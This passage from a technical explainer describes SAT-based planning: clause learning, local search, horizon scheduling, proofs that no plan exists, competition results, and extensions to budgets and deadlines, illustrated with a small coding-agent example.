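| patch₁ false | ¬patch₁ ∨ ¬D₂ | a patch in the last step would leave the new code undeployed |
| P₁ true | P₁ ∨ ¬P₂ ∨ patch₁ | the bug must already be fixed by time 1 |
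| patch₀ true | P₀ ∨ ¬P₁ ∨ patch₀ | only a patch in step 0 can have fixed it |
| T₁ false | ¬patch₀ ∨ ¬T₁ | patched code is untested |
| D₁ false | ¬patch₀ ∨ ¬D₁ | patched code is not yet deployed |
| deploy₁ true | D₁ ∨ ¬D₂ ∨ deploy₁ | the agent has to deploy in step 1 |

The clause ¬deploy₁ ∨ T₁ is now false, because the agent would be deploying untested code, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The solver has shown this without guessing, by following a chain of implications from the goal back to the beginning and then forward again.

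Solvers spend most of their time on unit propagation, so they avoid checking clauses unnecessarily. A clause can't force a variable's value while two of its literals are unassigned. The solver therefore watches two literals in each clause and checks the clause again only when one of them becomes false.

### Guessing and learning

At horizon 3, unit propagation sets eight of the 21 variables and then stops. The agent can't test in step 0 or patch in step 2, and the bug must be fixed by time 2. But the patch could still come in step 0 or step 1, so the solver has to try one.

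Suppose the solver guesses that patch₁ is true. Then T₂ and D₂ are false. The agent has to deploy in step 2 to reach the goal, but deploying requires T₂ to be true, so the guess fails. A simple solver would undo the guess and try the opposite value. A solver that uses conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) first works out which earlier values caused the failure. It resolves the violated clause with the clauses that forced its literals, taking the most recently forced literal first.

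| Resolve with | Result |
|---|---|
| (violated clause) | ¬deploy₂ ∨ T₂ |
| D₂ ∨ ¬D₃ ∨ deploy₂ | T₂ ∨ D₂ ∨ ¬D₃ |
| ¬patch₁ ∨ ¬D₂ | ¬patch₁ ∨ T₂ ∨ ¬D₃ |
| ¬patch₁ ∨ ¬T₂ | ¬patch₁ ∨ ¬D₃ |

The solver stops when only one literal in the result depends on the latest guess. Here that literal is ¬patch₁. The goal already makes D₃ true, so the learned clause rules out patching in step 1. The solver adds the clause to the formula and undoes its guess. Unit propagation then determines everything else, putting the patch in step 0, the test in step 1, and the deployment in step 2.

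In a formula this small, learning a clause does no more than trying the opposite value would. Learning helps more when the problem contains other choices. Suppose the solver had first guessed the answers to ten unrelated yes-or-no questions. Without learning, it could run into the same failure each time it revised one of those guesses, up to 1,024 times. The learned clause follows from the original formula and doesn't mention the unrelated guesses, so it rules out patch₁ whatever those guesses are.

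In *Planning as Satisfiability: Heuristics* (2012), Rintanen describes the procedure as a loop of guessing, propagating and learning. The loop ends with a plan if every variable has a value and no clause is false. If a contradiction appears while no guess is in force, as happens at horizon 2, the formula is unsatisfiable.

The solver can guess a value for any unassigned variable, and its choice of variable strongly affects the running time. The best-known general rule, VSIDS (variable state independent decaying sum), chooses the unassigned variable with the highest weight. Each variable's weight starts as the number of clauses it occurs in. Each learned clause adds one to the weights of its variables, and the solver regularly divides all weights by a constant, so recent failures count for more.

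Solvers also restart regularly, for example after every 100 failures. They drop all their guesses but keep the weights and learned clauses, so the next run goes differently. To save memory, they delete some learned clauses, but a solver that deletes too many could keep repeating the same search without finishing.

Each clause a solver learns follows from earlier ones, so the solver can write out its learned clauses as a proof that a formula is unsatisfiable. The SAT Competition's *Output Format* requires every solver in the annual contest's main track to produce such proofs, which separate programs check.

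### Random local search

Walksat, which solved many of the early planning formulas, starts by giving every variable a random value. It then repeatedly picks a false clause at random and flips one of its variables, which makes that clause true but may make others false. Usually it flips the variable that makes the fewest other clauses false, but with some fixed probability it picks one at random to avoid getting stuck. After too many flips, it starts again from a new random assignment.

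At horizon 2, Walksat can reach the assignment for "patch, deploy", which satisfies 36 of the 37 clauses. The only false clause is ¬deploy₁ ∨ T₁. Making T₁ true would break two other clauses, while making deploy₁ false would break one, so Walksat usually flips deploy₁. In the resulting assignment, the code is live without having been deployed. The next flip may make deploy₁ true again or make the goal false, and either way one clause is still false. Walksat can continue like this forever because the formula has no solution and Walksat cannot prove this.

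A planner that uses Walksat therefore has to set a time limit for each horizon. If time runs out, either no plan of that length exists or Walksat has failed to find one. If it then finds a plan at the next horizon, a shorter one may still exist. Nearly all efficient solvers since 2000 have used clause learning instead.

### A guessing rule for planning

VSIDS treats a planning formula like any other, without distinguishing facts from actions. Rintanen replaced it with a rule that uses the structure of plans. In any plan, each goal and each precondition of an action must either be true from the start or be made true by an earlier action.

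To choose a guess, the solver takes one of the goals and searches backward from the end of the plan. If it first finds an action in the plan that makes the goal true, it continues with that action's preconditions as new goals. If it first finds a time when the goal is false, it guesses that a suitable action happens at that time. This places the action at the earliest time at which the goal could become true and stay true, given the values assigned so far. Once every goal and precondition has support, the plan is complete, and the solver can set the remaining actions to false and let the remaining facts keep their previous values.

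For the coding agent at horizon 3, the search depends on which goal the solver takes first. If it starts with "the current code is deployed", it goes back to time 0, where D is false, and guesses that the agent deploys in step 0. That would deploy the old code and force the patch into step 1, which fails as before. The solver learns the same clause, ¬patch₁ ∨ ¬D₃, although this time it derived patch₁ instead of guessing it, and the plan follows. If the solver starts with "the bug is fixed", it guesses that the agent patches in step 0, and unit propagation fills in the rest without failure.

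For this choice, Rintanen added a rule that makes the solver start with the goal that must have become true earlier. Unit propagation has already shown that the bug must be fixed by time 2, while D₂ is still undecided, so the solver works on the bug first. A second refinement makes the solver favor actions that could happen at few other times.

A third refinement makes the search less rigid by having the solver collect several candidate actions and pick one at random or by its VSIDS weight. At first this helped only a little, and two candidates worked better than any larger number. Rintanen found that the longer lists included actions for other goals, which led the solver away from its current goal. After a cutoff was added to exclude most of these actions, lists of up to 40 candidates gave a substantial improvement. Computing the guesses takes 5% to 30% of the solving time.

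Rintanen reports that the rule often did substantially better than VSIDS on the standard planning benchmarks. According to an overview on Rintanen's website, the rule finds plans without any backtracking for all the problems in Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, and for almost all the logistics problems.

The new rule did worse than VSIDS on harder combinatorial problems. Porco and colleagues had translated 1,920 such problems, mostly about graphs, into planning. With a limit of five minutes per problem, Rintanen's planner solved 599 with VSIDS and 439 with the new rule. Most of the gap came from clique problems, where it solved 193 with VSIDS and 61 with the new rule. These problems involve finding a group of points that are all connected to each other. The new rule was slightly ahead on Hamiltonian paths (82 to 71). Rintanen thinks the rule's success on the standard benchmarks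 mainly reflects their simple structure, and these results support that.

### Which horizons to try

Planners usually try horizons 0, 1, 2 and so on until a formula is satisfiable. The first plan found has the fewest possible steps, because the solver has ruled out every shorter horizon.

The solver often spends most of its time on the last few unsatisfiable formulas. *Planning and SAT* by Rintanen plots solving times for six problems, and in four of them the time rises steeply up to the last unsatisfiable horizon and then drops. The peak is even more pronounced for harder problems. In the late 1990s, planning researchers turned away from SAT because of these long solving times and the size of the formulas.

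Intuitively, the peak comes one step below the shortest plan length because the solver has to exclude many assignments that are almost plans, like "patch, deploy" at horizon 2. At much shorter horizons, the goal is so far out of reach that a few deductions lead to a contradiction. At the shortest plan length, the solver needs to find only one plan, and every further step adds slack. The coding agent's formula, for example, has one solution at horizon 3 and nine at horizon 4.

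A planner can try fewer horizons by doubling the horizon until it finds a plan and then bisecting. If the shortest plan has seven steps, it tries 2, 4, 8, 6 and 7. If the shortest plan has 100 steps, it solves 13 formulas instead of the 101 needed to try every horizon from 0. This method requires that if a plan exists at one horizon, one also exists at the next, which is true when steps may be empty. If every step must contain an action and the only action flips a light switch, a plan for turning on a light that starts off exists at horizons 1, 3 and 5 but not at 2 or 4.

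Bisection must still prove that six steps are too few before it can establish that seven is the minimum, so it doesn't avoid the hardest formula. A planner that accepts any plan could stop at eight steps. But doubling the plan length may still produce a very hard unsatisfiable formula, and the planner can't try the next length until the solver has finished with it.

Rintanen's Algorithm A avoids this by working on several horizons at once. It starts *n* processes on the first *n* formulas and shares the computing time equally among them. When a process finds its formula unsatisfiable, it moves on to the next horizon that no process has started. As soon as any process finds a plan, they all stop.

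Suppose horizons 0 to 8 take one second each, horizon 9 takes an hour without yielding a plan, and horizon 10 yields a plan in ten seconds. Trying them in order takes just over an hour. Algorithm A, running four processes on a single processor, finishes in under 50 seconds. It spends nine seconds on horizons 0 to 8, then at most ten on each of the four processes still running. It would still finish in under 50 seconds if horizon 9 took a year, so its speedup over trying the horizons in order has no upper limit.

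Algorithm A is, however, never more than *n* times slower than trying the horizons one by one. The lowest unfinished horizon always has a process, which gets 1/*n* of the computing time. Even if none of the other processes finds a plan, the planner still works through the horizons in order at 1/*n* of the normal speed.

It can still get stuck if *n* or more hard unsatisfiable horizons follow each other, because they then occupy all the processes. Algorithm B has no fixed number of processes. Each horizon gets γ times as much computing time as the one before it, where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. If the lowest unfinished horizon gets one second, all of them together get

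$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

seconds. The lowest unfinished horizon thus always gets a share of 1 − γ, and by the same argument the loss is at most a factor of 1/(1 − γ). This is 2 for γ = 0.5 and 5 for γ = 0.8. In the example above, Algorithm B with γ = 0.8 finishes in about 72 seconds.

Rintanen shows the effect of γ on a blocks-world problem. With γ = 0.5, the solver had finished most of the time-consuming unsatisfiable formulas by the time it found a plan. With γ = 0.8, it found a plan at a later, easier horizon before completing them. The exact value of γ matters less than the choice of *n* in Algorithm A, because neighbouring horizons get similar amounts of time.

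In 2006, Rintanen, Heljanko and Niemelä reported that these strategies made planning as satisfiability far more efficient on some kinds of problems where it had previously done badly. The strategies keep many formulas in memory at once, so they depend on small encodings. They also no longer guarantee that the plan has the fewest steps.

Algorithms A and B both favour short horizons, which slows them down when every plan is long. Rintanen later tried Algorithm C, which gives equal time to horizons 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, up to hundreds or thousands. It has no comparable limit on how much time it can lose, but it is sometimes much better than A or B on problems with very long plans.

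### Showing that no plan exists

If a task is impossible, a planner that keeps trying longer horizons never stops. Suppose the coding agent no longer has a test action. Once it patches the code, T stays false, so it can never deploy the fixed version. The formula is unsatisfiable at every horizon, but each result rules out only plans up to the horizon tested.

One remedy is to increase the horizon up to a length that no shortest plan can exceed. The coding agent has eight states, so this bound is 7. In larger problems the bound is too large to reach in practice, and Rintanen notes that tighter bounds can't be computed efficiently.

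The solver can sometimes find a better bound itself. The planner drops the goal and adds clauses that require the state to be different at every time step. If this new formula is unsatisfiable at horizon *n*, the agent can reach every reachable state in fewer than *n* steps. Without the test action, the longest route that never repeats a state has two steps, deploying the old code and then patching it. The new formula is therefore unsatisfiable at horizon 3, and the agent's task is impossible if the ordinary formulas have no solution up to horizon 2.

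This bound can also be far too high. With 20 independent switches, any setting can be reached from any other in at most 20 flips, but a sequence of single flips can pass through all 1,048,576 settings without repeating any. The formula would therefore remain satisfiable up to horizon 1,048,575.

A better way, when it works, is to find an invariant that contradicts the goal. Without the test action, one such invariant is "if the bug is fixed, the tests have not passed and the current code is not deployed". It holds at the start because the bug isn't fixed yet. A solver can then check whether any single action breaks it, using a formula in which the invariant holds before the step and fails after it. That formula is unsatisfiable. Patching makes T and D false, so the invariant holds afterwards. Deploying requires T, so by the invariant it can only happen while the bug is unfixed, and the invariant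 still holds afterwards. Since the goal contradicts the invariant, no plan of any length can reach it.

Finding the right invariant is difficult. The weaker statement "the agent never has fixed code deployed" is also true in every reachable state, but it fails the one-step check. It allows a state in which the bug is fixed and the tests pass, from which the agent could deploy. The check includes this state even though it is unreachable. A program that searches for invariants has to find one that also rules out "fixed and tested".

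### Recent solvers

Most SAT solvers allow only true-or-false variables, so a planner needs a separate variable for each place a block could be. *Dsat* (Zhang, Zhou and Darwiche, 2026) presents a clause-learning solver whose variables can have many values. A literal in DSAT limits a variable to a set of values, such as "the block is at 1 or 3".

Handling many-valued variables directly makes unit propagation stronger. Suppose two variables, *X* and *Y*, have four values each, and there are two clauses, "*X* is 1 or 3, or *Y* is 1 or 2" and "*X* is 2 or 4". Unit propagation in DSAT immediately derives that *Y* is 1 or 2. In the usual translation into true-or-false variables, it derives nothing, because every clause has at least two open literals. When DSAT guesses, it can also restrict a variable to its most promising values without settling on one, which worked better in tests than always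 choosing a single value.

Zhang and colleagues tested DSAT on 38 blocks-world problems with 7 to 23 blocks. For each problem, they used the formulas for the shortest possible plan length and the four lengths just below it, where the unsatisfiable formulas that take longest to solve tend to be. On the problems with 23 blocks, DSAT took about 2 seconds on average, while CaDiCaL, a leading conventional solver, took about 90.

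These formulas suit DSAT well. With 23 blocks there are 1,058 possible actions, and DSAT represents the choice among them with one variable per step. Ordinary clauses that allow at most one action need a separate clause for each pair of actions, or about 559,000 per step. Without a more compact translation that uses extra variables, CaDiCaL ran out of time on most of the smallest problems. Blocks world was the only planning domain in the test. In domains where many actions can share a step, a single action variable per step would not be enough. On the other hand, DSAT still lacks many of the techniques that make CaDiCaL fast.

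Conventional solvers are improving as well. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by the SAtRes research group in Karlsruhe, gives results from the 2026 SAT Competition. The winner of the main track combined the solver Kissat with Satsuma, a program that detects symmetries, and solved 276 problems with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. Symmetries are common in planning, for instance when ten pieces of cargo are interchangeable. The group's own solver, Mallob, won the parallel track by solving 300 problems on 32 cores with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. On 800 cores with a limit of 200 seconds each, it solved 301.

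The 2026 competition also has separate categories for solvers that AI systems have written or tuned. According to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, these solvers face the same limits as the others but can't win the regular prizes. A team from Huawei and Huazhong University of Science and Technology won the category for satisfiable formulas in the parallel AI track, according to 机器之心 (2026), *LLM For Algorithm Design，华为联合团队斩获SAT 2026大赛AI赛道冠军*. The team used language models to propose changes to a solver's code, tested each version and kept the better ones. This largely promotional article also says that AI-tuned solvers had to beat the best conventional one to receive an award, but *Competition Tracks* doesn't list this condition.

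Yiwen Sun and colleagues (2026) used language models to improve the heuristics of clause-learning solvers. Their system, AutoSAT, beat the older solver MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of problems and Kissat on 4. If the code is correct, such changes, like Rintanen's rule, affect only how quickly a solver reaches its answer. The competition's proof checks guard against false claims that a formula is unsatisfiable.

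In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that SAT takes exponential time in the worst case even if no clause has more than three literals. The model's argument relies on an algorithm that counts satisfying assignments in less than exponential time, and OpenAI reports a computer-checked proof for a weaker but still subexponential bound. The algorithm won't speed up any planner. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

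## How SAT-based planners compare with other planners

SAT-based planners beat the best specialised planners in 1996 and 2004 but fell far behind in between. This uneven record mostly reflects whether the planner has to find a shortest plan and how tightly the problem restricts the possible plans.

### The 1996 experiments

Kautz and Selman tested nine problems from three domains (rockets, logistics and the blocks world) that were very hard for the planners of the time. They mainly compared their approach with Graphplan. Graphplan had already beaten the older planners Prodigy and UCPOP on rocket problems, so they did not run those two, and they made the rocket problems harder in order to challenge Graphplan. To solve the formulas, they used Walksat and Tableau, a systematic solver that can also prove that no solution exists. They stopped any run after ten hours.

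The table gives times in seconds for four of the hardest problems. A dash means that the program produced no plan.

| Problem | Steps / actions | Graphplan | Walksat, formula from Graphplan's graph | Walksat, direct encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rocket-ext.a | 7 / 34 | 520 | 4.7 | 0.1 |
| logistics.c | 13 / 65 | – | 240 | 1.9 |
| bw_large.b | 9 / 18 | 27,115 | – | 22 |
| bw_large.d | 18 / 36 | – | – | 937 |

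Graphplan took seven and a half hours to solve the planning problem bw_large.b, while Walksat took 22 seconds. Only Walksat with a direct encoding found a plan for bw_large.d, which has 19 blocks.

The comparison in the last column is unfair to Graphplan, because Kautz and Selman wrote the direct encodings by hand, using what they knew about each domain, while Graphplan had only the general STRIPS description. The column before it is fairer, because a program produced those formulas from Graphplan's own planning graph. With them, Walksat was still about a hundred times faster than Graphplan on rocket-ext.a and solved logistics.c, on which Graphplan failed. But in the blocks world, the automatically produced formulas were too large for either solver, so success there depended entirely on the handwritten ones.

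The times also leave out building the formulas (a small part of the total on the harder problems) and proving that no shorter plan exists. Tableau proved that 17 steps are too few for bw_large.d, though it could not find the 18-step plan itself. None of the methods tried could rule out a 12-step plan for logistics.c directly, but Graphplan proved that logistics.b, a cut-down version of the same problem, needs more than 12 steps, so logistics.c does too.

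Graphplan scaled better than either SAT solver on an artificial domain built to test whether planners can put actions in the right order. The structure of the problems repeatedly led Walksat in the wrong direction.

### The competitions from 1998 to 2006

Blackbox met the objection about handwritten formulas by generating its formulas from a planning description. In 1998 it entered the first International Planning Competition, where Kautz recalls that it did as well as the best entrants, most of them variants of Graphplan. In the 2000 competition its performance was "abysmal", and planners that search through states with a heuristic dominated, along with Graphplan-style ones. Nobody entered a version of SATPLAN in 2002, and many researchers dismissed the earlier success as a fluke.

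The early rules of the International Planning Competition made things harder for Blackbox. According to Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023 International Planning Competition*, the organisers first gave optimal planners their own track in 2004. Before that, a planner that proved every shorter horizon impossible competed directly with planners that stopped at the first plan they found.

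SATPLAN04 won the new optimal track by a wide margin. The judges rated it the fastest and most robust planner in five domains and second best in two. The best result for any other planner was second place in two domains. In 2006 its successor shared first place with MaxPlan, another SAT-based planner.

SATPLAN04 had no new encodings, so better encodings can't explain the comeback. It even lacked Blackbox's routine for working out which facts and actions exclude each other. Kautz says there was no time to include it, while Kautz, Selman and Hoffmann, in *SatPlan*, say the extra clauses would have made some formulas too large for memory. The 2006 version computed the exclusions again but wrote clauses only for the inferred pairs of facts, not the inferred pairs of actions, which let it solve harder problems.

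Kautz gives two reasons for the 2004 result. One is that SAT solvers had become much faster. To show this, Kautz ran solvers from different years on the same kind of processor, using formulas from the competition's Airport domain. Times are in seconds, and a dash means the solver crashed or found no solution within 24 hours.

| Clauses | SATO (1997) | Satz (1997) | zChaff (2001) | MiniSat (2003) | Siege (2004) |
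|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31,089 | 13.23 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 143,838 | – | 4.85 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 750,269 | – | – | 13.92 | 2.55 | 4.85 |
| 894,643 | – | – | 14.75 | 10.03 | 8.68 |
| 13,849,105 | – | – | 846.72 | 27.80 | 12.74 |

The solvers of Blackbox's time could not handle the three largest formulas. All the formulas in the table are for the shortest possible plan length, so the table leaves out the often harder work of ruling out shorter plans.

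Kautz's other reason is that the 2004 problems were inherently harder. Most of the earlier competition problems were easy to solve with heuristic search, and Jörg Hoffmann had proved that in many of those domains a planner needs to backtrack only a polynomial number of times. Many of the 2004 domains came from real applications and had no such obvious shortcut. Kautz argues that hard problems are the right test for a general planner, since people can write a fast special-purpose program for an easy domain. This view favors his own work on SAT-based planners, but he adds that commercial uses of planning usually involve hard problems.

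### Easy plans and hard plans

A heuristic search planner such as Fast Downward keeps track of the states it has reached. It repeatedly picks a promising one, tries the actions available there, and estimates how far each new state is from the goal. Many planners get this estimate by solving a simplified problem in which actions never make a fact false.

Suppose a truck has to deliver 100 parcels and has unlimited fuel. Each delivery lowers a heuristic-search planner's estimate of the distance to the goal, and no delivery interferes with another, so the planner goes almost straight to the goal. Unlike this planner, a SAT-based planner has to guess the plan's length in advance, and its formula grows with every step, even if nearly any order of deliveries would work.

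Suppose the truck has just enough fuel for the best route. Driving uses no fuel in the simplified problem, so routes that leave the truck stranded get equally good estimates. The planner detects the mistake only when the tank is empty, and it may then repeat it on thousands of similar routes. A clause-learning solver can trace the failure to a few choices, such as two long trips early in the plan, and learn a clause that excludes every plan that combines them at those steps.

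The same problem can be loose or tight depending on how short a plan the user wants. In the blocks world, a simple polynomial-time method finds a plan at most twice as long as the shortest by moving blocks to the table first and then building the required stacks. Kautz and Selman calculate that on bw_large.d this method would give a plan of 58 actions, with 12 moves that go by way of the table. Walksat's plan of 36 actions avoids 11 of those 12 detours. The only hard part is working out which detours to avoid and in what order to make the direct moves, and a user who accepts 58 actions can skip it.

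### Madagascar

If this account is right, a SAT-based planner should do much better on ordinary problems when it doesn't search for a shortest plan. Rintanen's *Madagascar* describes such a planner, which comes in three versions.

| Version | How the solver picks its guesses | Horizons tried |
|---|---|---|
| M | the general rule, VSIDS | 5, 10, 15 and so on, with more time for short ones |
| Mp | Rintanen's rule for planning | the same as M |
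| MpC | Rintanen's rule for planning | each about 1.4 times the last, with equal time |

Rintanen compared the horizon of each plan that Mp found with the longest horizon Mp had proved too short. For plans of more than about 50 steps, the solver had typically left the 30 to 50 horizons in between undecided, in most cases because those formulas were far too hard for it. Rintanen considers the ability to skip such formulas the most important single improvement to SAT-based planning, and finds that the choice of encoding, which researchers had studied almost exclusively for years, matters less.

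In the 2014 competition, MpC came second and M third in the "agile" track, which scores only speed. Madagascar was also a component of IBACOP2 and IBACOP, which took the first two places in the track for good but not necessarily optimal plans. Both are portfolios, which divide the available time among several planners.

On the standard competition problems, Rintanen reports that SAT with the planning rule typically matches other methods. The heuristic search planners failed to solve some problems within the five-minute limit that Mp solves with fewer than ten dead ends, and they still had no plan for a few of those after eight hours. So heuristic search has no general advantage on loosely constrained problems when neither kind of planner has to prove anything about plan length, but it does keep an advantage on very long plans. Mp solves few problems whose plans have much more than 200 steps,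 and MpC can handle plans with thousands of steps before it runs out of memory.

The graph problems that Porco and colleagues translated into planning are small but tightly constrained, so they test the other half of the explanation. The table compares Madagascar's results on these problems with those of two heuristic search planners, LAMA and YAHSP.

| Kind of problem | Number | M | Mp | LAMA | YAHSP |
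|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clique | 600 | 193 | 61 | 37 | 61 |
| Colouring | 280 | 66 | 64 | 1 | 18 |
| Hamiltonian path | 200 | 71 | 82 | 65 | 54 |
| *k*-colourability | 480 | 111 | 122 | 114 | 113 |
| Matching | 160 | 80 | 69 | 35 | 33 |
| SAT | 200 | 78 | 41 | 39 | 0 |
| Total | 1,920 | 599 | 439 | 291 | 279 |

M solved twice as many problems as LAMA, as the account predicts. However, half of its lead comes from the clique problems, and the four planners performed about equally well on *k*-colourability. The 200 problems in the SAT row were originally satisfiability problems, so it's not surprising that a SAT solver does well on them.

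Rintanen also argues that the competition problems favour search through states, because the same community developed the problems and the planners together. Rintanen wrote Madagascar and so is not neutral, but the graph results show how much the ranking depends on who chooses the problems.

### The 2023 competition

SAT was almost absent from the classical tracks of the 2023 International Planning Competition, which had 65 entries built on 24 code bases. *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks* (Fišer and Pommerening, 2023) lists 13 groups of techniques that the entrants used. Most are kinds of heuristic and state-space search, and SAT is not among them. Ragnarok, a portfolio of several search methods, won the optimal track. Two more portfolios, Scorpion Maidu and Levitron, won the track for plan quality.

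The organisers did not test a SAT-based planner as a baseline, so this is not evidence that one would have lost. Outside the optimal track, their baseline was LAMA, which had won in 2011. It scored 40.28 in the agile track, while the official winner, DecStar, scored 40.25. By this measure, twelve years of work on heuristic search had not improved speed, at least on these seven domains.

The optimal track would have suited a planner like SATPLAN poorly, because the rules required the lowest total cost, while SATPLAN guarantees the fewest steps. In the Folding domain, for example, plans contain long sequences of free actions that only check whether a folding is legal. Each of these actions makes the formula larger but adds nothing to the cost. But a SAT-based planner might have done well on three of the seven domains, which were puzzles from competitions in answer set programming, a branch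 of logic programming whose solvers work much like SAT solvers.

Related methods did compete in other tracks. In the track for problems that involve numbers, one of the two teams entered OMTPlan, which uses SMT, an extension of SAT to numbers and other data types. Taitler and colleagues report that the other team's heuristic search planners won every category, but that OMTPlan was the best planner on 17% of the problems.

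In hierarchical planning, the problem includes recipes for breaking large tasks into smaller ones. Three of the 11 hierarchical planning entries used SAT, constraint programming or both. Of these, Aries was runner-up in an optimal category, and LTP beat every rival in three domains of an agile category. Some researchers, including Dominik Schreiber, did not enter their planners because they were organising the competition. Schreiber's SAT-based planner Lilotane had come second in 2020.

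### Comparisons with Fast Downward in 2025 and 2026

Filipe and Behnke ran the most detailed recent comparison, on 882 hard-to-ground problems, and also included Fast Downward. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. The table shows how many problems each planner solved in its better setting. The last column leaves out the GED domain, which has 312 problems.

| Planner | Method | Shortest plan | Any plan | Any plan, without GED |
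|---|---|---|---|---|
| New encoding, binary | SAT, partly grounded | 463 | 593 | 516 |
| LiSAT | SAT, not grounded | 427 | 606 | 496 |
| Powerlifted | search, not grounded | 168 | 742 | 456 |
| Fast Downward | search, grounded | 216 | 666 | 354 |
| Madagascar | SAT, grounded | 102 | 284 | 101 |

When the plan must be a shortest one, the new encoding solves more than twice as many problems as Fast Downward. When any valid plan is accepted, both search planners solve more problems than the new encoding, but only because of the GED domain, where Fast Downward solves all 312 problems and the new encoding solves 77. In the other eight domains combined, the two SAT-based planners that avoid full grounding still solve more problems than the search planners under this looser requirement.

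Grounding matters at least as much here as the choice between SAT and search. Madagascar uses SAT but does worse than Fast Downward in every column. In the test for shortest plans, Madagascar also had to put one action in each step and try every horizon in order, which took away most of what makes it fast. On problems that ground easily, Fast Downward would lose by less.

Zhang and colleagues call SAT-based planning with their solver DSAT "competitive" with Fast Downward on their blocks-world problems, but this is weak evidence because they give no running times for Fast Downward.

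SAT can have a larger advantage when the task is to count plans. Speck and colleagues' method counted 1.5 billion plans for a single problem in the blocks world, and 8.9 trillion in a domain about restoring power supplies. K*, a search planner that lists plans one by one, found no more than about 10 million in either domain. The SAT-based method did worse in some other domains, partly because it used Madagascar's grounding program, which failed on some problems that Fast Downward's can handle.

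## Numbers, time, preferences and uncertainty

Requests to agents usually involve budgets, deadlines and preferences, which yes-or-no facts express badly or not at all. The same construction still works, but the clauses may contain arithmetic or carry weights, so they need a different kind of solver. Uncertainty about an action's effects is harder to handle and needs a different kind of formula.

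### Money and other quantities

Suppose the coding agent pays 4 dollars for each test run and 3 dollars for each deployment, patching is free, and the budget is 9 dollars. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) extends SAT by letting clauses contain arithmetic comparisons alongside true-or-false variables. The encoding then needs only one new variable for each time *t*, the money left *mₜ*. These are the new clauses for the start and step 0.

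| Family | Clauses |
|---|---|
| Initial state | m₀ = 9 |
| Preconditions | ¬test₀ ∨ (m₀ ≥ 4) and ¬deploy₀ ∨ (m₀ ≥ 3) |
| Effects | ¬test₀ ∨ (m₁ = m₀ − 4) and ¬deploy₀ ∨ (m₁ = m₀ − 3) |
| Frame axiom | (m₁ = m₀) ∨ test₀ ∨ deploy₀ |

Without the frame axiom, the solver could refill the budget while the agent patches. With all the clauses, two of the six plans of at most four actions remain. One is to patch, test and deploy, and the other is to patch twice, then test and deploy. The four excluded plans test or deploy twice and cost at least 10 dollars.

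Plain SAT can handle whole-dollar amounts if a program writes each amount in binary and encodes subtraction as clauses. *ConstraintLLM* (2025) calls this bit-blasting and notes that it produces large formulas. Bit-blasting also doesn't cover quantities that can take any real value, such as litres of fuel.

Wolfman and Weld, in *Combining linear programming and satisfiability solving for resource planning* (2001), describe LPSAT, an early solver for such mixed formulas. A SAT solver treats each comparison as a true-or-false variable and looks for an assignment. A linear-constraint solver then checks whether the comparisons set to true can hold together. If they can't, the SAT solver adds a clause that rules out the combination and continues its search.

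With a budget of 6 dollars and a horizon of 3, the true-or-false part of the coding agent's formula still gives the plan patch, test, deploy. The linear solver receives m₀ = 6, m₁ = m₀, m₂ = m₁ − 4, m₂ ≥ 3 and m₃ = m₂ − 3. The first four conflict because only 2 dollars are left for a deployment that costs 3, so the learned clause leaves out the fifth comparison. Shorter clauses rule out more assignments, so LPSAT looks for a conflicting set that would no longer conflict if any comparison were removed.

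Such a set can also explain to a user why a request is impossible. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) uses an SMT planner for industrial automation. When the planner finds no plan, it returns the conflicting constraints. In the example, these would be the budget and the prices of testing and deploying.

Numbers make it harder to prove that no plan of any length exists. If a quantity can grow forever, there is no upper limit on the length of a shortest plan. In general, whether a numeric plan exists is undecidable, so no program can answer correctly for every problem. According to *Symbolic Pattern Temporal Numeric Planning with Intermediate Conditions and Effects* (Cardellini and Giunchiglia, 2026), two numeric variables and one true-or-false variable are enough to make the problem undecidable. If the constraints are linear, a solver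 can still determine whether a plan exists within a fixed horizon.

Numeric plans often repeat an action many times, which would normally take many steps. Cardellini and Giunchiglia (2026), in *Exploiting Search in Symbolic Numeric Planning with Patterns*, avoid this by giving each step a "pattern", a list of actions in a suggested order. The solver chooses how many times in a row to run each suitable action, including zero times. If a call to a paid service costs 2 dollars, one variable with the value 30 can represent 30 calls, which lower the balance by 60 dollars. Because the balance falls steadily, the formula only has to check that the agent can afford the first and last calls.

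Four versions of the pattern-based planner solved between 315 and 330 of 420 test problems, while the best planner that doesn't use patterns solved 276. The 2023 planning competition supplied 400 of the problems. The other 20 came from the same researchers' earlier work, but they are too few to explain the gap. Heuristic search won every numeric category in the 2023 competition, so SMT has caught up quickly in numeric planning.

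### Deadlines and durations

One way to represent time is to have a step for every minute. This works for small whole numbers, but a plan that lasts an hour then needs 60 steps even if it has only three actions. Shin and Davis (2005), in *Processes and Continuous Change in a SAT-based Planner*, showed that a formula needs to represent only the moments at which something changes. Each of these moments gets a numeric variable for its clock time, and the solver chooses the value. This allows planning as satisfiability to handle continuous time, which some researchers had argued was impossible because an action can start at infinitely many moments.

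Suppose patching takes 30 minutes, testing 20 and deploying 5, and each action's effects occur when it ends. Let τᵢ be the clock time of step *i*. In the version of the scheme that Rintanen presents, clock times must increase from one step to the next, and preconditions must hold when an action starts. An effect depends on an action that may have started several steps earlier. For the test, this condition is

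$$c_i = \bigvee_{j<i} \big(\text{test}_j \land \tau_i - \tau_j = 20\big)$$

which is true if a test started exactly 20 minutes before step *i*. Three rules connect it to the rest of the formula:

- If cᵢ is true, then T (the tests pass) is true at step *i*.
- If T is true at step *i* but was false at the step before, then cᵢ is true. This is the frame axiom.
- If a test starts at step *i*, some later step has a clock time exactly 20 minutes after it.

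The last rule ensures that every effect has a step at which it can occur. Without it, the solver could avoid an unwanted effect by having no step at the time the effect would occur.

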